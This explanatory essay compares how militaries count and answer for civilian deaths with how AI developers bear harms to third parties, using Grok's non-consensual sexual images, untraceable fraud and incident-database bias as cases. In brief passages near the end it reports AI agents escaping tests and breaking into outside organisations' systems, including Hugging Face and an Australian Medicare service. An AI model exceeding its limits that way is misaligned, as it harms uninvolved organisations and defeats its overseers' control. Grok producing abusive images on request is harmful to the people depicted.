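In April 2025 three US airstrikes in Yemen killed 153 civilians and injured 243, by the Department of War's count. Outlook India's *Pentagon Review Confirms 153 Civilian Deaths From US Campaign Against Yemen Houthis* reports that the department decided condolence payments were not appropriate in these cases and did not explain why in detail. Even if it had divided $3 million among the families of the dead, each death would have cost it less than $20,000, which is far too little to affect the choice of a target.

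The military also counts the civilian deaths it causes. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, it visited none of the sites in Yemen and interviewed nobody there, relying instead on intelligence, imagery and public reports. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian casualties, thinks at least 258 civilians may have died. The Pentagon was still assessing 15 other reported incidents.

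### What civilian deaths cost a military

Civilian deaths can still hurt a military in other ways. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks likely to harm them excessively compared with the military advantage. In February 2026 a US airstrike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 children, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program*. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Such a finding damages a government's reputation but doesn't punish anyone by itself.

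The strike also had political consequences, since members of Congress questioned both Hegseth and the admiral in charge about it. Officers may worry more about the strategic harm. Analysts told ProPublica that civilian deaths undermine American aims and help insurgents recruit. Ten Democratic senators also warned Hegseth of damaged alliances, local resistance and longer wars, in a letter quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*.

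The Pentagon had responded to such concerns in 2022 by setting up a programme to protect civilians. Its specialists worked inside the regional commands, studied how people lived in combat zones and sometimes argued against a strike. In early 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders whether he should cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or abolish the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut, the smallest of the three, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would make its forces more likely to misidentify targets.

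Hegseth overruled them. The programme shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and Central Command kept one of its 16 specialists. The programme's main centre went from 40 staff to nine, and officials said in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) that it could not investigate the Minab strike. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the United States sent no delegation to a civilian protection meeting held by a multinational group it had co-founded.

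Nobody has shown that these cuts caused the deaths in Minab, but early reports on the military's investigation attributed them to outdated intelligence, the kind of error the specialists were there to catch. The programme had cost an estimated $80 million a year, a trivial sum for the Pentagon. In April 2026 the Pentagon's policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, and the same commanders backed him. If Hegseth agrees, pressure from Congress and his own officers will have restored about a third of the programme after hundreds of deaths, much as a software company repairs a product after release.

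The commanders' answers suggest that militaries don't always ignore harm to outsiders. Officers who had to win the wars thought that protecting civilians helped them fight well, while a politician further from the battlefield thought it got in the way. Something similar may happen inside an AI company if the engineers who would have to deal with a failure have less say over a release than the executives who want the sales.

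### Grok's images of real people

In December 2025 xAI gave all Grok users tools to generate and edit images, according to Virginia's lawsuit as reported in AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Within weeks, people on X were asking Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. The victims were mostly women and included celebrities and politicians, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. People who had never used Grok could be victims, because anyone with a picture of them could make the request.

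The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that at least 23,000 images were child sexual abuse material.

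Grok was doing what its users asked, so it was reliable in a narrow sense. The customers who might have punished xAI by leaving included the people causing the harm. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company removed standard safeguards to attract tens of millions of new users. If he is right, demand from users made the product more dangerous to everyone else.

Some of Grok's users chose their victims, which is another difference from war, where a soldier's own side may regret a civilian's death as a mistake.

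xAI first restricted the image tools on X to paying subscribers. Virginia's lawsuit argues that this only made the abuse profitable. In mid-January the company stopped all users on X, including subscribers, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. It also blocked the creation of such images in countries where they are illegal. On the five-step scale this is restricted access, but xAI imposed it only after the launch had done its damage.

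The restrictions were incomplete. Virginia alleges that users could still make such images through Grok's separate app and website. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the platform.

Governments had more effect than customers. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily banned Grok, and Britain, France and Italy opened investigations, according to the Sunday Times article *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026). Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its revenue for the most serious breaches. The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Hendrix and Jahangir's *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*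 (2026). The Commission's investigation was still open in early December. Virginia and Oregon sued in November.

Regulators got part of a feature withdrawn within weeks, which no single victim could have done, but final decisions and court judgments take much longer. xAI had changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence by the time Virginia sued.

X itself also had to assess the danger. European law requires the largest social networks to identify the risks their services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A social network that assesses its own harm to others has a reason to find little of it, as does a military that counts the civilians it has killed.

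xAI says that sexual images of minors, or of real people who did not consent, have no place on Grok, and that the authorities should prosecute users who try to make them. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make such images, while plaintiffs in other lawsuits blamed the company itself (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Both can be at fault, because the user chooses the photograph and the developer decides whether its system will produce the image.

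It is unclear whether the scandal drove ordinary users away. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users for the last quarter of 2025, but the scandal began only as that quarter was ending. The share of Ramp's customers that paid the company was rising in October 2026, so business buyers did not abandon it in the longer run.

### Harms that are hard to trace

A woman who found an altered picture of herself on X could tell which system had made it, but victims of fraud often can't tell which system was used against them. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), lists scams, fraud, blackmail and intimate images made without consent among the harms people already use AI to cause. It finds these harms well documented but says there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

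Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. A related problem in markets is that a developer has little financial reason to prevent a harm that nobody can trace to it.

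Suppose that criminals use a chatbot to write messages that cheat 10,000 people out of $2,000 each, a total loss of $20 million. A lawsuit would cost each victim more than they lost, and few could find out whose model wrote the message. If 1% sue the developer and half of those win back their money, the developer pays $100,000, or 0.5% of the harm. In the earlier release game, a developer had to bear more than 15% of the harm to third parties before it would test its model first.

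Now suppose a single company loses the whole $20 million because somebody else's agent damaged its computers. The company can afford lawyers and has kept records of the attack. If the company has an even chance of winning, the developer should expect to pay $10 million. The total loss is the same in both cases, but only the second gives the developer enough reason to wait.

Delay makes it even harder for victims to recover anything. A coding agent might leave a flaw in a hospital's software that thieves find four years later. The patients whose records they steal may never learn that an agent wrote the code, and by then the developer will have replaced that model and several of its successors.

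Civilians in a war face some of the same problems. A family in Sanaa knows immediately that a missile has destroyed its home, but it does not know who chose the target or on what evidence, and the attacker holds the records.

### Counting who gets hurt

Nobody knows what share of AI failures harm third parties. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, names the people or groups allegedly harmed in each case, so a researcher could sort its entries by whether the victims were buyers, users or outsiders. But the archive depends mostly on news reports, and journalists hear about some kinds of failure far more often than others. A company whose agent has wiped its records would usually rather keep quiet, while the victim of a deepfake may go to the press for help.

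This can badly distort the result. Suppose a database has 100 entries, 60 about harm to third parties and 40 about harm to buyers or users. If journalists learn of half of the failures that harm third parties but only a tenth of the others, then 120 failures harmed third parties and 400 harmed buyers or users. The true share that harmed third parties would be 23%, not 60%. Harms that nobody traces to an AI system would bias the count the other way, because they never enter the database.

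The share of incidents also doesn't measure the share of victims, because the archive groups reports of the same event into one incident. A scandal that humiliates thousands of women may count the same as a chatbot that misleads one customer. And many entries concern deliberate misuse, in which the system worked as its user intended, so they provide little evidence about reliability.

How much of the harm falls on outsiders also depends on the period examined. Among the best-known product launches of 2023–2025, only Grok's antisemitic posts clearly harmed third parties. The agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, however, mainly harmed organisations uninvolved in the tests. If agents continue to replace chatbots, outsiders will probably bear a larger share of the harm, because an agent can act on computers that its owner doesn't control.

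### Where third parties have more power than civilians

Third parties can try to sue, as the estate of Suzanne Adams did after her son killed her, whereas US law gives civilians almost no claim for harm in combat. But Anders Bergsten, a lawyer quoted by the Sunday Times, called taking a platform to court "a really difficult and heavy process" because of the emotional toll on victims. In January 2026, The Decoder reported, the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims of AI-made nude images sue the people who created the images, but this would deter users more than developers.

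A state can partly overcome this problem by suing over thousands of small harms at once. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer-protection law, so 10,000 violations would cost the company $25 million. Virginia mainly claims that the company misled consumers about its safeguards, so the suit only indirectly punishes harm to women who may not have been its customers. Still, no official in Yemen can sue the Pentagon this way in an American court.

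Some third parties also have influence that most civilians lack. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, is well known to every AI developer, and the Australian government, whose Medicare statistics service another agent entered, can write new laws. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop work after the Hugging Face attack, so the victim's influence alone doesn't explain that decision. But a company like Hugging Face can investigate a break-in and publicize it. A teenager whose classmates have altered her photograph is much more like a civilian than Hugging Face is.

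Sometimes the same fault endangers both buyers and outsiders, as when an AI agent ignores its limits. Buyers' caution about such faults then protects outsiders too. In war, too, the poor target recognition that led Patriot crews to kill allied airmen could also have led them to shoot down an airliner. Central Command made a similar point when it told Hegseth's staff that protecting civilians had made its strikes more accurate.

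Users' and outsiders' interests no longer overlap when a system harms outsiders by doing what its user asks, as Grok did when it produced the pictures people requested.
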